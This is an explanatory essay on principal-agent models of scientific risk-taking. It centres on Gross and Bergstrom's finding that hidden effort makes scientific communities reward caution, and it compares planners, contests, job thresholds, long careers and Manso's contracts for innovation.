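When effort is hidden, the bonuses still need a one-to-six ratio to get a scientist to choose a risk of 0.4, but their average must also make up for the effort of working. They must therefore be 0.222 and 1.333, about 22 times as large as without hidden effort. Variance grows with the square of the bonuses, so it is almost 500 times as large. Either effort or risk-taking would be fairly cheap to motivate alone, but motivating both requires bonuses that are large and also keep the one-to-six ratio.

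If the community in the example could see risk but not effort, it could require a given level of risk directly and give the same bonus for every paper.

| What the community can see | Preferred risk | Output | Scientist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and risk | 0.400 | 1.800 | 0.942 |
| Effort only | 0.400 | 1.800 | 0.942 |
| Risk only | 0.361 | 1.792 | 0.905 |
| Neither | 0.305 | 1.755 | 0.858 |

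If the community can see how risky projects are, it recovers part of the loss, but it still prefers a risk below 0.4, because any bonus for publishing exposes scientists on bold projects to more bad luck. It recovers the whole loss if it can see how hard scientists work.

Curry questions whether effort is hard to observe, and suggests that better line management in universities could track it and perhaps reward it directly. Musser suggests that researchers who billed their hours as lawyers do might have more job security and take more risks, but Bergstrom told him: "I don't want anybody looking over my shoulder and counting face time." The model leaves out any dislike of being monitored. If scientists do dislike it, some may prefer working unmonitored on cautious projects to being monitored on risky ones.

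### When effort also improves the papers

In real research, hard work makes papers better as well as more frequent. Nobody has proved that the community still chooses too little risk in this more general case. Gross and Bergstrom expect the result to hold under most reasonable assumptions, and it does in an example they computed. They have found no counterexample, and they say they may have failed to find the right proof.

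The proof breaks down at two points. Better papers are now stronger evidence of effort as well as of risk, so the community might pay more for them just to motivate work, and μ_r no longer has to be positive. Extra risk may also strengthen or weaken the incentive to work, so the third cost no longer drops out. If the rewards that motivate effort were steep enough, they could push scientists beyond the output-maximising risk, and tolerating the excess might then cost the community less than correcting it. The paper calls this scenario far-fetched but cannot rule it out.

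Rewards for hard work may sometimes encourage too much risk, because a scientist who does the minimum can often still publish something routine. In a modified version of the three-result example, a half-hearted scientist on the safest project gets an ordinary paper 60 per cent of the time and never a major one, and hard work costs 0.2 more than half-hearted work. An ordinary paper is then weak evidence of hard work, so the best schedule pays a bonus more than nine times as large for a major paper as for an ordinary one. Scientists then choose a risk of about 0.44, above the output-maximising 0.40. If half-hearted scientists published nothing, the same cost of work would lead to a risk of about 0.37.

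This example does not refute the conjecture. It has only two levels of effort, and its rewards must deter scientists from becoming lazy and cautious at the same time. Gross and Bergstrom let effort vary continuously and assume that checking small changes is enough, which excludes such a jump. The example does suggest that the direction of the effect depends on what scientists can publish with little effort. If minimal work produces nothing, most of the incentive to work comes from the premium for publishing at all, which favours caution. The community has to motivate effort through the rewards for major papers when minimal work produces steady routine ones, and those rewards favour risk.

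## How much progress is lost, and who would choose otherwise?

Gross and Bergstrom put amounts on the loss in a numerical example, which also allows a comparison with other ways of setting the rewards.

### Solving the example

A scientist who puts effort e into a project of risk r publishes with probability e(1 − r). The value of a published result follows an exponential distribution with mean r, so most results are worth less than the average and a few are worth several times as much. Average output is er(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when e = 1 and r = 0.5. Effort lowers the scientist's utility by 0.1e², pay w raises it by √w, and total pay equals total output.

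By Holmström's rule, the utility of pay under the best schedule rises in a straight line with the value of a paper. It is u₀ for no result and a + bv for a result of value v, which gives an average utility from pay of

u₀ + e(1 − r)(a − u₀ + br)

Scientists must not gain from taking slightly more or less risk, which requires a − u₀ = b(1 − 2r). With that substitution, the average becomes u₀ + eb(1 − r)². Each extra unit of effort then adds b(1 − r)², which has to match its marginal cost of 0.2e, so

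b = 0.2e/(1 − r)²

The average utility from pay is therefore u₀ + 0.2e², and the payoff after the cost of effort is u₀ + 0.1e². The budget determines u₀:

u₀² + 0.4e²u₀ + 0.04e³ · ((1 − r)² + r²)/(1 − r)³ = er(1 − r)

At full effort and a risk of one half, this reduces to u₀² + 0.4u₀ + 0.16 = 0.25, so u₀ is 0.161 and the payoff is 0.261. The community prefers the combination of risk and effort with the highest payoff.

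Gross and Bergstrom compare the community with a social planner, an imagined authority that sets rewards to maximise scientific output first and scientists' welfare second. They also mention a "soft-money" contract, which here pays each scientist exactly what their results are worth. They report outputs of 0.203 and 0.25 and a payoff of 0.40. The other figures below follow from their equations.

| Arrangement | Risk | Effort | Output | Payoff | Equivalent sure pay |
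|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and risk are visible | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| The community sets the rewards | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.203 | 0.336 | 0.190 |
| A planner sets the rewards | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.130 |
| Pay equals the value of the result | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.116 |

The last column expresses each payoff as the guaranteed wage that would leave a scientist working at full effort equally well off. The planner gets 0.047 more output than the community does and gives all of it to the scientists, but they are worse off by the equivalent of 0.060 in guaranteed pay because the extra risk to their livelihood harms them more than the extra output helps.

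Paying scientists the value of their results produces more output than the community's tradition, because everyone works at full effort. But it makes them even more cautious, and it leaves them worst off, because those who fail get nothing.

### What the planner pays for

The planner and the community differ most in how they treat dull papers:

| Result | Pay from the community | Pay from the planner |
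|---|---|---|
| Nothing publishable | 0.068 | 0.026 |
| Barely publishable | 0.139 | 0.026 |
| Worth 0.5 | 0.353 | 0.314 |
| Worth 1 | 0.665 | 0.923 |
| Worth 2 | 1.583 | 3.100 |

The community pays about twice as much for a barely publishable paper as for a failure. The planner pays the same for both, because the premium b(1 − 2r) is zero when the risk r is one half. With no premium, the utility of pay rises in proportion to the value of the result, so scientists who maximize their average utility also maximize their average output.

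The planner gives a larger reward than the community only for results worth more than about 0.59. About 15 per cent of scientists on the planner's schedule produce such a result. The other 85 per cent would have received a larger reward from the community for the same result.

### How much of the loss is due to caution?

Output is 19 per cent lower under the community's tradition than under the planner's schedule. Only about a third of that loss comes from caution, and the rest comes from scientists working less. If they took the community's level of risk but worked at full effort, output would be 0.234, a loss of 6 per cent.

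The difference is larger in the version of the example where effort also improves the papers. There, a scientist publishes with probability √e(1 − r), and published results are worth r√e on average. This is Model 1 in Gross and Bergstrom's preprint, which gives an output of about 0.174 under the community's tradition, 30 per cent below the maximum. Solving for the community's choice gives a risk of about 0.43 and an effort of about 0.71. The caution alone would reduce output by only 2 per cent.

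These figures are small partly because output is nearly flat around its peak in the chosen formula. In the earlier example with two projects, the community gave up a quarter of its output by choosing the safe one. The output lost to caution in a real field depends on how much more its bold projects produce, which cannot be determined from the model.

Averages also understate the loss of major discoveries. In the simpler case, 1,000 scientists produce about 68 results worth more than 1 on the planner's schedule, compared with about 37 in the community. For results worth more than 2, the planner's schedule yields about 9 and the community fewer than 3. The community makes up part of the difference with more papers of modest value, so a field could look productive and still make far fewer breakthroughs than it would on the planner's schedule.

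The community gains little from holding back so much. If it chose full effort and a risk of 0.40, output would be 0.24, or 96 per cent of the maximum, and the payoff would fall only from 0.336 to 0.329, equivalent to losing about 0.006 in sure pay. Near the community's favourite point, scientists are almost indifferent between arrangements that differ a good deal in output. Getting the last 4 per cent of output takes a much steeper schedule, which makes scientists much worse off.

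### Why does no planner appear?

Gross and Bergstrom argue that a planner could not do the job, because only specialists can judge what a discovery is worth. The planner would have to ask the scientists and end up passing on their collective judgement.

The argument is incomplete, because ranking results and deciding how steeply to reward them are separate tasks. A funder with no knowledge of chemistry could ask chemists to name the best paper of the year and then decide for itself how much money to award for it.

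The specialists could undo much of this, though. Suppose the planner announces the schedule above and relies on referees for the value of each paper. If the referees rated a barely publishable paper at 0.26 instead of 0, and a paper worth 1 at only 0.82, their colleagues would receive exactly what the community would have paid them. A shared habit of overrating weak papers and underrating strong ones would be enough, without any conspiracy. Since scientists prefer the flatter schedule, they have a reason to keep that habit.

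Outsiders have some evidence that doesn't pass through referees. *Science as a Public Good* (Yin, Dong and colleagues, 2021) traced which scientific papers appear in American government documents, news reports and patents. "Hits", the 1 per cent of papers in each field and year that other scientists cite most, made up 16.3 per cent of the papers in government documents, 18.5 per cent of those in the news and 10.5 per cent of those in patents. The public therefore tends to use the work that scientists rate highly, and a planner could in principle reward public use. But such use can take years to appear, and journalists and officials may be choosing papers because scientists already rate them highly.

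A planner would also need to control prestige as well as money. Money is easier to control, and a funder who offers larger prizes for major discoveries acts as a planner in a small way. But the scientific community would still decide how much prestige each discovery earns.

### A failure, or a fair price?

Gross and Bergstrom say that scientists' frustration with their own caution isn't necessarily a sign of badly designed institutions. They give the example of funders who run programmes for high-risk research but ask applicants what their previous grants produced. These signals conflict, but they may be a reasonable compromise when the scientific community can verify only results.

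Scientists can argue that they bear the risk while others get most of the benefit. If a bold project fails, the public loses almost nothing, because thousands of other projects are under way, but the failure may end the scientist's career. When effort is hidden, someone has to bear that uncertainty, and scientists can fairly object to a reward schedule that makes them bear more of it.

The strength of that case depends partly on what the payoff measures. The preprint equates it with researchers' well-being and calls the planner "benevolent". The journal version drops both descriptions and treats the payoff only as a record of what scientists prefer. On that reading, scientists are worse off under the planner's schedule only in the sense that they would vote against it. Their vote helps predict what a self-governing community will do, but it doesn't show that the public should accept the result.

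Whether the public would choose differently depends on how much a discovery is worth to people outside science. In the example, society gives the scientific community one unit of resources for each unit of output. If the output is worth only that much, extra output brings the public no net gain, and the community's choice is the best anyone could make with effort hidden. If it is worth more, the community ignores a benefit to people who have no say in its customs, and from their point of view its scientists will take too little risk and put in too little effort.

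How much more it would have to be worth depends on how far the public wants to go. Suppose society raised the budget just enough to keep scientists as well off as they are under their own tradition.

| Output | Budget needed | Extra budget per extra unit of output, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.203 | 0.203 | – |
| 0.240 | 0.246 | 1.2 |
| 0.250 | 0.310 | 6.4 |

The middle row is worthwhile if a unit of output is worth even 20 per cent more to the public than it pays now. The last step is worthwhile only if a unit is worth more than six times what the public pays now. So a public that values science highly has good reason to want bolder research than scientists would choose for themselves, but it seldom has reason to want as much risk as the planner, who considers only output and accepts more risk until output stops rising.

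Advocates of research funding put its value well above its cost. ITIF's *Government Funding* (2025) repeats the Washington think tank's estimate that a 20 per cent cut in federal research and development would cost the American economy nearly 1.5 trillion dollars. The federal total was a little over 190 billion dollars in 2025, so such a cut would save less than 40 billion a year. ITIF campaigns for more public research, and its estimate covers research in general rather than the difference between bold and cautious projects. But even if the estimate is several times too high, it suggests a benefit that the community's own bargain leaves out.

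Scientists can leave, which also limits what the public could impose. If other jobs offered them a payoff of 0.30, a planner would have to raise their payoff from 0.261 to match. Lowering the risk from 0.50 to about 0.46 would achieve this and reduce output only from 0.250 to 0.248. Competition from other employers would thus protect scientists from the harshest schedules with very little loss of progress.

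### Do scientists' customs serve scientists?

All of this assumes that the community picks the reward tradition that suits its members best. Gross and Bergstrom justify this assumption by arguing that scientists designed their own institutions, such as hiring norms and tenure standards, and that these last only as long as scientists support them. But a custom can also survive because nobody can change it alone. A hiring committee that thinks its field overrates publication counts still has to choose someone whom other departments, journals and funders will respect.

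Committees also have their own aims. A university that competes for a famous scientist gains prestige and grants, but everyone who hoped for such an offer bears the greater uncertainty. If many universities compete this way, rewards may become steeper than scientists would collectively choose, and research may become bolder.

The people who run a field are also not typical of it. Editors, panel members and heads of department mostly reached those posts through successful research, so they are likely to come from the small group that a steep reward schedule favours. Gross and Bergstrom avoid this difficulty by assuming that all scientists are alike, so the same rewards suit everyone. They acknowledge that different scientists would prefer different rewards, and that they don't understand the internal politics of science well enough to work out whose preference would win.

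Scientists may also care about progress for its own sake. This would not make any one of them work harder, but they would take total output into account when choosing a tradition for everybody. In the example, moving to full effort and a risk of 0.40 costs each scientist about 0.006 in sure pay and adds 0.037 to average output. If scientists valued an extra unit of average output only a sixth as much as an extra unit of pay, they would prefer the bolder arrangement. They would still find the planner's schedule unattractive unless they valued output more than pay.

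Scientists' self-government is under pressure in the United States. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed new rules for federal grants. Song reports in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (2026) that the rules would let political appointees decide which research matters most and end a project at any time, for any reason. The American Institute of Biological Sciences states in its appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that appointees could override independent peer reviewers. The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments, and Congress has barred the office from finalising the rules until December 11, 2026.

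Appointees with these powers would weaken the community's control over money, but they would not be the planner in the model. They would not control prestige, they would depend on specialists as much as any planner would, and the rule does not commit them to maximising discoveries. A power to cancel grants when priorities change would also make scientists' livelihoods riskier without helping anyone identify who worked hard or aimed high, and in the theory that kind of uncertainty does harm with no offsetting benefit.

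### Does the money follow the results?

The model's conclusions also depend on society giving more to a more productive community. If the budget were fixed, scientists in the model would do best to share it equally and do no work, because nothing they produced would increase it.

Tying only part of a community's funding to its output shifts the loss from caution towards low effort. Suppose society guaranteed half of what the community receives in the example and tied the rest to output, at half the old rate. Effort would fall from 0.87 to about 0.47 and output from 0.203 to about 0.11, but risk would rise slightly, from 0.37 to about 0.41. A community that asks for less work can use weaker incentives, which discourage risk less. Secure funding should therefore lead scientists to work less rather than to take fewer risks.

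American budgets show little sign of a close link. The science policy scholar Dan Sarewitz showed in *Does Science Policy Matter?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that civilian research had taken between 10 and 12 per cent of civilian discretionary spending (the part that Congress sets each year) since the mid-1970s. Research funding rose and fell with the budget as a whole. The large exceptions had political causes. NASA's budget grew about fifteenfold between 1960 and 1966 because of the race to the Moon, and the budget of the National Institutes of Health doubled between 1998 and 2003 because of effective lobbying, a sympathetic Congress and a brief surplus.

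Pielke (2025), in *Science Policy without Science or Policy*, updated the series and found that research averaged 12.5 per cent of discretionary spending under George W. Bush, 11 per cent under Obama, 9.5 per cent in Trump's first term and 10.5 per cent under Biden. The White House then proposed 7.3 per cent for 2026, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, did appeal to results, saying "More money has not meant more scientific discovery". Yet in October 2026 the *New York Times*, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Is Dismantling the U.S. Scientific Research Machine* (2026), reported that the government was still spending about 200 billion dollars a year on research, roughly as much as earlier administrations.

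Gross and Bergstrom describe the budget as a long-standing arrangement that emerges over many rounds, so it need not change with each year's results. Support for science would presumably fade if discoveries dried up for a generation, but that effect is too slow to give today's scientists much reason to design their customs around it.

The assumption fits individual fields better than science as a whole. In its support, Gross and Bergstrom cite Yin and colleagues, who compared American funding per paper across 294 subfields with how often government documents, news reports and patents drew on each subfield's papers. The three measures together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in funding. The comparison cannot show whether wider use leads to more funding, since better-funded subfields may produce more useful papers, or a topic such as cancer may attract both money and attention.

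If fields win money by being useful, each has a reason to reward hard work even when the total for science is fixed, because a field that relaxed would lose money to its rivals. The "community" of the model is best understood as a single field. Competing fields would push their members harder than scientists as a whole would want, since much of what one field gains another loses. The rivalry would produce more discoveries for the public but no more money for scientists to share.

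## Could hidden choices produce too much gambling instead?

Economists also use hidden action to explain why people take too much risk. After the financial crisis of 2008, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that pay practices at some banks had led to excessive risk-taking. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, study the general problem of motivating someone who can also gamble. So it isn't obvious why hidden choices should make scientists cautious.

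Near the risk that maximises output, a little more risk spreads scientists' results out without changing the average. Scientists avoid this extra spread and take too little risk if each extra unit of a result's value adds less to the utility of their reward than the one before, and they take too much risk if it adds more. In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, scientists are cautious because they miss the premium for publishing anything at all if they fail.

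### Rewards that climb steeply

For someone with u(w) = √w, a gamble becomes attractive when pay rises faster than the square of a result's value. Suppose a result worth 1 earns 1, a result worth 2 earns 9, and a worthless result earns nothing. The utilities are 1, 3 and 0. A project with a 40 per cent chance of a result worth 2, and otherwise a worthless result, gives an average utility of 1.2, while a sure result worth 1 gives 1. The scientist would therefore choose the gamble, although its average output is only 0.8.

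Companies sometimes create such a schedule on purpose. A stock option pays nothing until the share price passes a set level, and then pays more with every further rise. *Risk, Managerial Effort, and Project Choice* (David Hirshleifer and Yoon Suh, 1992) studies managers who choose both how hard to work and how risky a project to take on. The curvature of the pay schedule affects which project they choose, so options can offset a manager's caution or lead the manager to take too much risk. The employer in such models has interests of its own, unlike the community in Gross and Bergstrom's model.

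That difference also changes the effect of a minimum on pay. Scientists in Gross and Bergstrom's model also cannot earn less than zero, but their community chooses to pay 0.068 to someone with no result, so a scientist who gambles and fails still has something to lose. An employer who wants effort at the lowest cost pays as little as possible for failure and puts the money into rewards for outstanding results, which are the strongest evidence of work. An agent who is already at the minimum then loses nothing by gambling.

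### An agent who can add luck

In Barron and colleagues' model, the agent works, privately sees a provisional result, and can then freely add noise to it, as long as the average stays the same. A fund manager who is behind in November, for example, can move into riskier investments. The agent adds noise whenever a gamble between a worse and a better result gives more expected utility than keeping the provisional one.

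The employer gains nothing from letting the agent gamble. Wherever the agent would gamble, the employer can instead pay an amount that gives the agent the gamble's average utility, and this costs less if either side dislikes risk. The best contract therefore never lets the agent's utility rise with output at an increasing rate, a condition that Barron and colleagues call the "no-gaming constraint". For a risk-neutral agent with a floor under pay, the constraint binds everywhere, and the best contract pays a fixed share of output. For a risk-averse agent, it may bind only over some ranges of output. In a typical case, utility rises in a straight line for low results and follows Holmström's rule for high ones.

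In Gross and Bergstrom's model, scientists choose their risk at the start and cannot add noise later. Letting them do so would make no difference in the numerical example, because the schedule already satisfies the no-gaming constraint. In that example, utility jumps once, between producing nothing and producing something, and then rises in a straight line, so a scientist with a modest paper would gain nothing by staking it on a fair gamble.

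The two theories therefore agree about well-designed rewards. Excessive gambling appears when the schedule is badly designed, or when something prevents a smooth one.

### Effort that goes into choosing

Scientists do much of their work before a project begins, reading and running pilot studies to find out which idea is worth pursuing. Lambert (1986), in *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects*, modelled executives who similarly work to learn how profitable the available projects are and then select one. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, scientists instead put their effort into carrying out the project. Lambert found that the conflict of interest could lead to too much or too little investment in risky projects, depending on the conditions.

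A case simpler than Lambert's, with illustrative numbers, shows how hidden choices can lead to too much gambling. A manager can take a sure project worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 if it succeeds. The gamble's chance of success is equally likely to be 0, 0.45 or 0.75, and the manager can find out which at a cost of 0.03. The gamble is worth taking only at 0.75. The manager does not mind risk, but the manager's pay cannot fall below zero.

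The owner's cheapest way to make the manager investigate is to pay 0.09 for the sure project, 0.225 for a successful gamble and nothing for a failed one. But if the gamble's chance of success is 0.45, the manager expects 0.101 from it and takes it, although it is worth only 0.9 to the owner. The owner could prevent this by paying 0.135 and 0.3 instead, but average pay would rise by 0.045 and the owner would gain only 0.033 from the better choices.

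The owner cannot pay generously for the sure project because a manager who never investigated would choose it. If the gamble looked better to someone who hadn't investigated, choosing the sure project would be evidence of work, and the owner would reward caution more. In science, this suggests that rewards for choosing well should favour bold projects in fields where the routine project is the obvious default.

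Whether hidden choices lead to too much gambling also depends on what the principal can infer from a failure. In *Optimal Project Management*, the riskier way of working is also the faster one, and effort does not affect the chance of a breakdown, so a breakdown is evidence of risk-taking, not idleness. The principal penalises breakdowns only near the end of the project, when there is more to lose. Szydlowski (2019), in *Incentives, project choice, and dynamic multitasking*, likewise finds that a single contract can produce overinvestment at some times and underinvestment at others.

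### Contests for a single prize

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, each scientist's reward depends on the value of their own result, regardless of what others produce. In a tournament, the prize goes to whoever does best. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models a tournament in which contestants choose both the average of their output, through effort, and how widely it varies. In the only equilibrium, they take excessive risk and exert little effort.

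Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 1. Each rival's output is effort e plus normally distributed luck with standard deviation σ, and effort costs e²/2. Extra effort changes the winner only when the contest is close, and close contests become rarer as σ rises. Each rival's best effort is 1/(2σ√π), which is 0.56 when σ is 0.5 and 0.28 when σ is 1. Each wins half the time either way, so both prefer the noisier contest, where they can work less. Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the most moderate output.

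The low effort depends on letting contestants add as much luck as they like. In *Gambling in Contests* (2022), contestants can choose any fair gamble around their effort as long as output does not fall below zero, and gambling can then raise both effort and earnings. Suppose ten contestants compete for a prize of 1, with an effort cost of e². Without gambles, they have to vary their effort unpredictably, because a rival could narrowly beat anyone predictable. They put in 0.18 on average and compete away the whole value of the prize. With gambles, luck makes their output unpredictable, so each can put in a steady 0.22 and ends up 0.05 better off on average. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) find that when contestants choose their own risk, giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort for a wide variety of cost functions. So contests do encourage gambling,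 but this need not mean low effort.

In these contests, taking more risk makes results more variable without raising the average. In science, bolder projects can produce more on average, so some extra risk would be welcome. Contests do harm when they push scientists to take more risk than the level that maximizes average output.

### A job with a bar

A field can give a good paper slightly more esteem than a fair one, and Gross and Bergstrom's reward schedule can vary smoothly in the same way. Academic posts are indivisible, so a job market has a threshold that candidates either meet or miss.

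Suppose a job requires three solid papers or one breakthrough, and a candidate has time for three projects. Safe projects succeed nine times in ten and yield solid papers. Risky ones succeed three times in ten and yield breakthroughs. Three safe projects meet the requirement with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and three risky ones with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, so a candidate who has to commit in advance chooses the safe projects. Mixing is worse than either. For example, a candidate with two safe projects and one risky one has only a 0.3 chance.

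Candidates who can choose projects one at a time should start with a safe one. If it fails, they can no longer write three solid papers and should switch to risky projects, which leaves them a chance of 0.51.

If the department instead asks for four solid papers, safe projects can no longer meet the standard, so every candidate gambles. They would gamble even if a breakthrough came only one time in ten, because three risky projects would still give them a 0.271 chance of meeting the standard, while safe projects would give them none. If a solid paper is worth 1 and a breakthrough 4, a candidate's average output from three such gambles is 1.2, against 2.7 from three safe projects. Here hidden choices do produce too much risk, because the standard is stricter.

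The same reversal occurs in Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example if scientists receive a fixed reward for every result above a cutoff K instead of the community's schedule. A scientist then maximises the chance of clearing the cutoff, which at full effort is (1 − r)e^(−K/r), where e is the base of natural logarithms. The best choice of risk, r, satisfies K = r²/(1 − r).

| Cutoff | Risk chosen | Output at full effort | Share who clear the cutoff |
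|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.197 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.238 | 32% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 18% |
| 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.236 | 8% |
| 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.196 | 2% |

Raising the cutoff moves scientists from too much caution to too much risk, with the change at a success rate of about 18 per cent. High cutoffs also weaken scientists' incentive to work, because they are unlikely to win the prize. With a cutoff of 1, scientists put in an effort of only 0.67, even if the whole budget goes to those who clear it. Output falls to 0.158, below the 0.203 under the community's own tradition.

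In *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004) study contests with a fixed proportion of winners. They show that contestants do better by taking more risk when fewer than half of them win, and less risk when more than half do. If scores follow a bell curve and one candidate in ten wins, a candidate who doubles the spread of their own score raises their chance from 10 to 26 per cent. If nine in ten win, the same change lowers it from 90 to 74 per cent. If everybody doubles the spread, the score needed to win changes too and nobody gains. The threshold in the table is lower than one half because scientific results in that example are lopsided, with many small ones and a few large.

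### The student who expects to lose

Bergstrom told Musser that he used to advise graduate students to play it safe. Recently one replied that the game was so hard, and losing so nearly certain, that "I'm willing to gamble quite aggressively". One remark cannot show how common this attitude is, but the reasoning is sound. When the only outcomes that matter are getting a job or not, maximising average utility means maximising the chance of the job, whatever a person's risk aversion. Even a very cautious person should therefore choose the long shot if steady work would not be enough to get the job.

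The student will gamble only if they believe the steady route will fall short. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) shows that people who overrate themselves may take less risk than rational contestants. They think they are the favourite, and more luck in the contest would hurt a favourite's chances. Two students with the same record could therefore reasonably make opposite choices if they judge their prospects differently.

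Crowded job markets can also select the wrong people. In *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) modelled contestants of high and low ability who choose between a safe and a risky strategy, and gave tenure decisions as one example. Suppose half the candidates are able, and a safe project always shows who they are. A successful gamble beats every safe result, and gambles succeed with probability 0.3 for able candidates and 0.2 for the others. With two candidates, both do best to play safe, and the department hires an able one 75 per cent of the time. With a very large number, everyone has to gamble, and that share falls to 60 per cent. Fang and Noe (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?* and find that laxer standards can make selection more meritocratic.

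### Races to be first

Under the rule of priority, a laboratory has to finish before its rivals. Suppose each laboratory can use a steady method that takes three years or a risky one that takes two years with probability 0.4 and five years otherwise. If two laboratories are racing and one uses the steady method, the other wins half the time with the steady method but only 40 per cent of the time by gambling, so the steady method is better. If four are racing and the other three use the steady method, the fourth wins only a quarter of the time by doing the same, so gambling is better.

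Gambling is wasteful for a single laboratory, since the risky method takes 3.8 years on average. But when four laboratories gamble independently, at least one finishes in two years 87 per cent of the time, and the first result arrives after 2.4 years on average instead of three. The public cares when the first laboratory finishes, so risks that look excessive for each laboratory may be good for science. This advantage disappears if the laboratories all bet on the same idea, since they would succeed or fail together.

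### What tips a field one way or the other

Hidden choices can lead to too much caution or too much gambling, depending mainly on how the standard for a post or grant compares with what steady work produces. Scientists whose routine papers are enough to keep a post or renew a grant have something to lose and little to gain from a long shot, while those whose routine papers will not earn a first post have reason to gamble. Both kinds of scientist can work in the same department, so a field may be too cautious in one part and too bold in another, and an average over the whole field would hide both problems.

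The number of rivals and the value of second place matter for the same reason. A field that shares credit among several groups, or has few people working on each question, is closer to Gross and Bergstrom's model than a field with a crowded race and a single winner. Long odds also encourage risk only if bold work can meet the standard for success. If hiring committees count papers, and count a breakthrough as just one, a higher standard makes candidates look for safer and quicker projects.

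Scientists would not choose a high cutoff for themselves. In the example with a cutoff of 1, their payoff is about 0.045, compared with 0.336 under the tradition they prefer. Steep, all-or-nothing rewards are more likely to come from a shortage of posts, which the members of a field do not control, than from the field's customs. Gross and Bergstrom's result therefore fits best where scientists can spread rewards as they like, and worst at entry to the profession, where candidates far outnumber posts.

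## Do long careers and job security solve the problem?

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, each scientist attempts one project and the community judges it once. Real scientists attempt many projects, and some eventually get jobs that are hard to lose. Either fact might keep one failed project from damaging a scientist's livelihood.

### Judging a record instead of a result

A long record shows effort more clearly than a single result because luck averages out. Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, studied an insurer and a client who deal with each other over many years. The insurer charges a low premium as long as the client's average claims stay close to those of a careful person, and a higher one otherwise. The allowance for bad luck shrinks as the record grows. If neither side minds waiting, they do as well as if the insurer could see how careful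 the client was. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, reached a similar result for people who would rather be paid sooner but are still fairly patient. In his model, the principal adds up output over a long period and punishes only a large shortfall.

Long careers help less with bold work, because it takes much longer to judge. Suppose a half-hearted scientist succeeds half as often as a hard-working one, and the community wants to set a pass mark so that it misjudges no more than about 5 per cent of either kind. If hard-working scientists succeed in nine projects out of ten, it needs to see 12 projects. If they succeed in three out of ten, it needs to see about 80. At two years per project, that takes 24 years for a cautious scientist, which fits within a career, and about 160 years for a bold one.

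Fortunately, the community can motivate people without being that certain. Suppose a scientist divides the same total work among n independent projects, and each success adds the same amount to the utility of the final reward. Each project now costs c/n, so the bonus for a success has to be c/(np). The variance of the scientist's utility from pay is then

c²(1 − p)/(np),

which is the variance from the single-project case divided by n. The table applies this to the safe and risky projects from before, with c = 0.4, and adds a long shot that succeeds one time in twenty and is worth 30. Its average output is 1.5, the highest of the three.

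| Projects judged together | Payoff, safe (0.9) | Payoff, risky (0.3) | Payoff, long shot (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.509 | not possible |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.607 | not possible |
| 5 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.544 |
| 10 | 0.548 | 0.678 | 0.694 |
| Effort visible | 0.549 | 0.695 | 0.825 |

Two projects are enough to make the risky kind better than the safe kind, and with ten the long shot is best of all. Longer records therefore reduce the conflict, and the bias against the risky project in the earlier example depends heavily on the scientist having only one attempt.

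Whether a long career helps depends roughly on np, the number of successes a scientist can expect. Someone who spends a career on three long shots will probably have none, which leaves the community in much the same position as after one failed project.

The table also assumes that the projects are independent, but a scientist's projects often share a method or a central idea, and ten projects that rest on the same mistaken idea fail together. It further assumes that the reward can wait until all the results are in, or that the scientist can borrow against it. At three years per project, ten projects take thirty years, while a university that decides after six years whether to keep someone has the results of only two.

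### When an early failure should pay

A record also shows the order in which successes and failures came. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) explains why the order matters. In Manso's model, an agent works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the agent can shirk, use a known method, or try a new one whose chance of success nobody knows. The new method looks worse than the known one at first, but better after it succeeds once.

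In Manso's main numerical case, shirking succeeds with probability 0.25 and the known method with probability 0.5. The new method succeeds with probability 0.3 on the first try. If it succeeds, the chance of a second success rises to 0.7, and if it fails, the chance falls to about 0.13. An agent who explores therefore tries the new method once, keeps it after a success and goes back to the known method after a failure. Economists call it exploitation when an agent uses the known method throughout.

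The principal and the agent are both risk neutral, but pay cannot fall below zero, so the principal cannot fine an agent who fails. The principal sees only successes and failures and looks for the lowest pay that makes the agent choose to explore. The known method costs the agent 1 per period. If the new method costs 1.2, Manso's formulas give the following.

| Results, in order | Probability if exploring | Probability if using the known method | Probability if shirking first, then using the known method | Total pay to induce exploring | Total pay to induce the known method |
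|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 17.67 | 8 |
| Success, failure | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 4 |
| Failure, success | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 6.83 | 4 |
| Failure, failure | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 2.83 | 0 |

The principal pays 4 for every success, regardless of order, if it wants the known method used. If it wants exploration instead, it pays more for two failures than for a success followed by a failure.

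An explorer whose first attempt succeeds has probably found something good and will usually succeed again, so a success that does not last is nearly three times as likely to come from someone using the known method. That is why it earns nothing. An early failure is 1.4 times as likely to come from an explorer as from someone using the known method, so paying 2.83 for it draws people away from that method.

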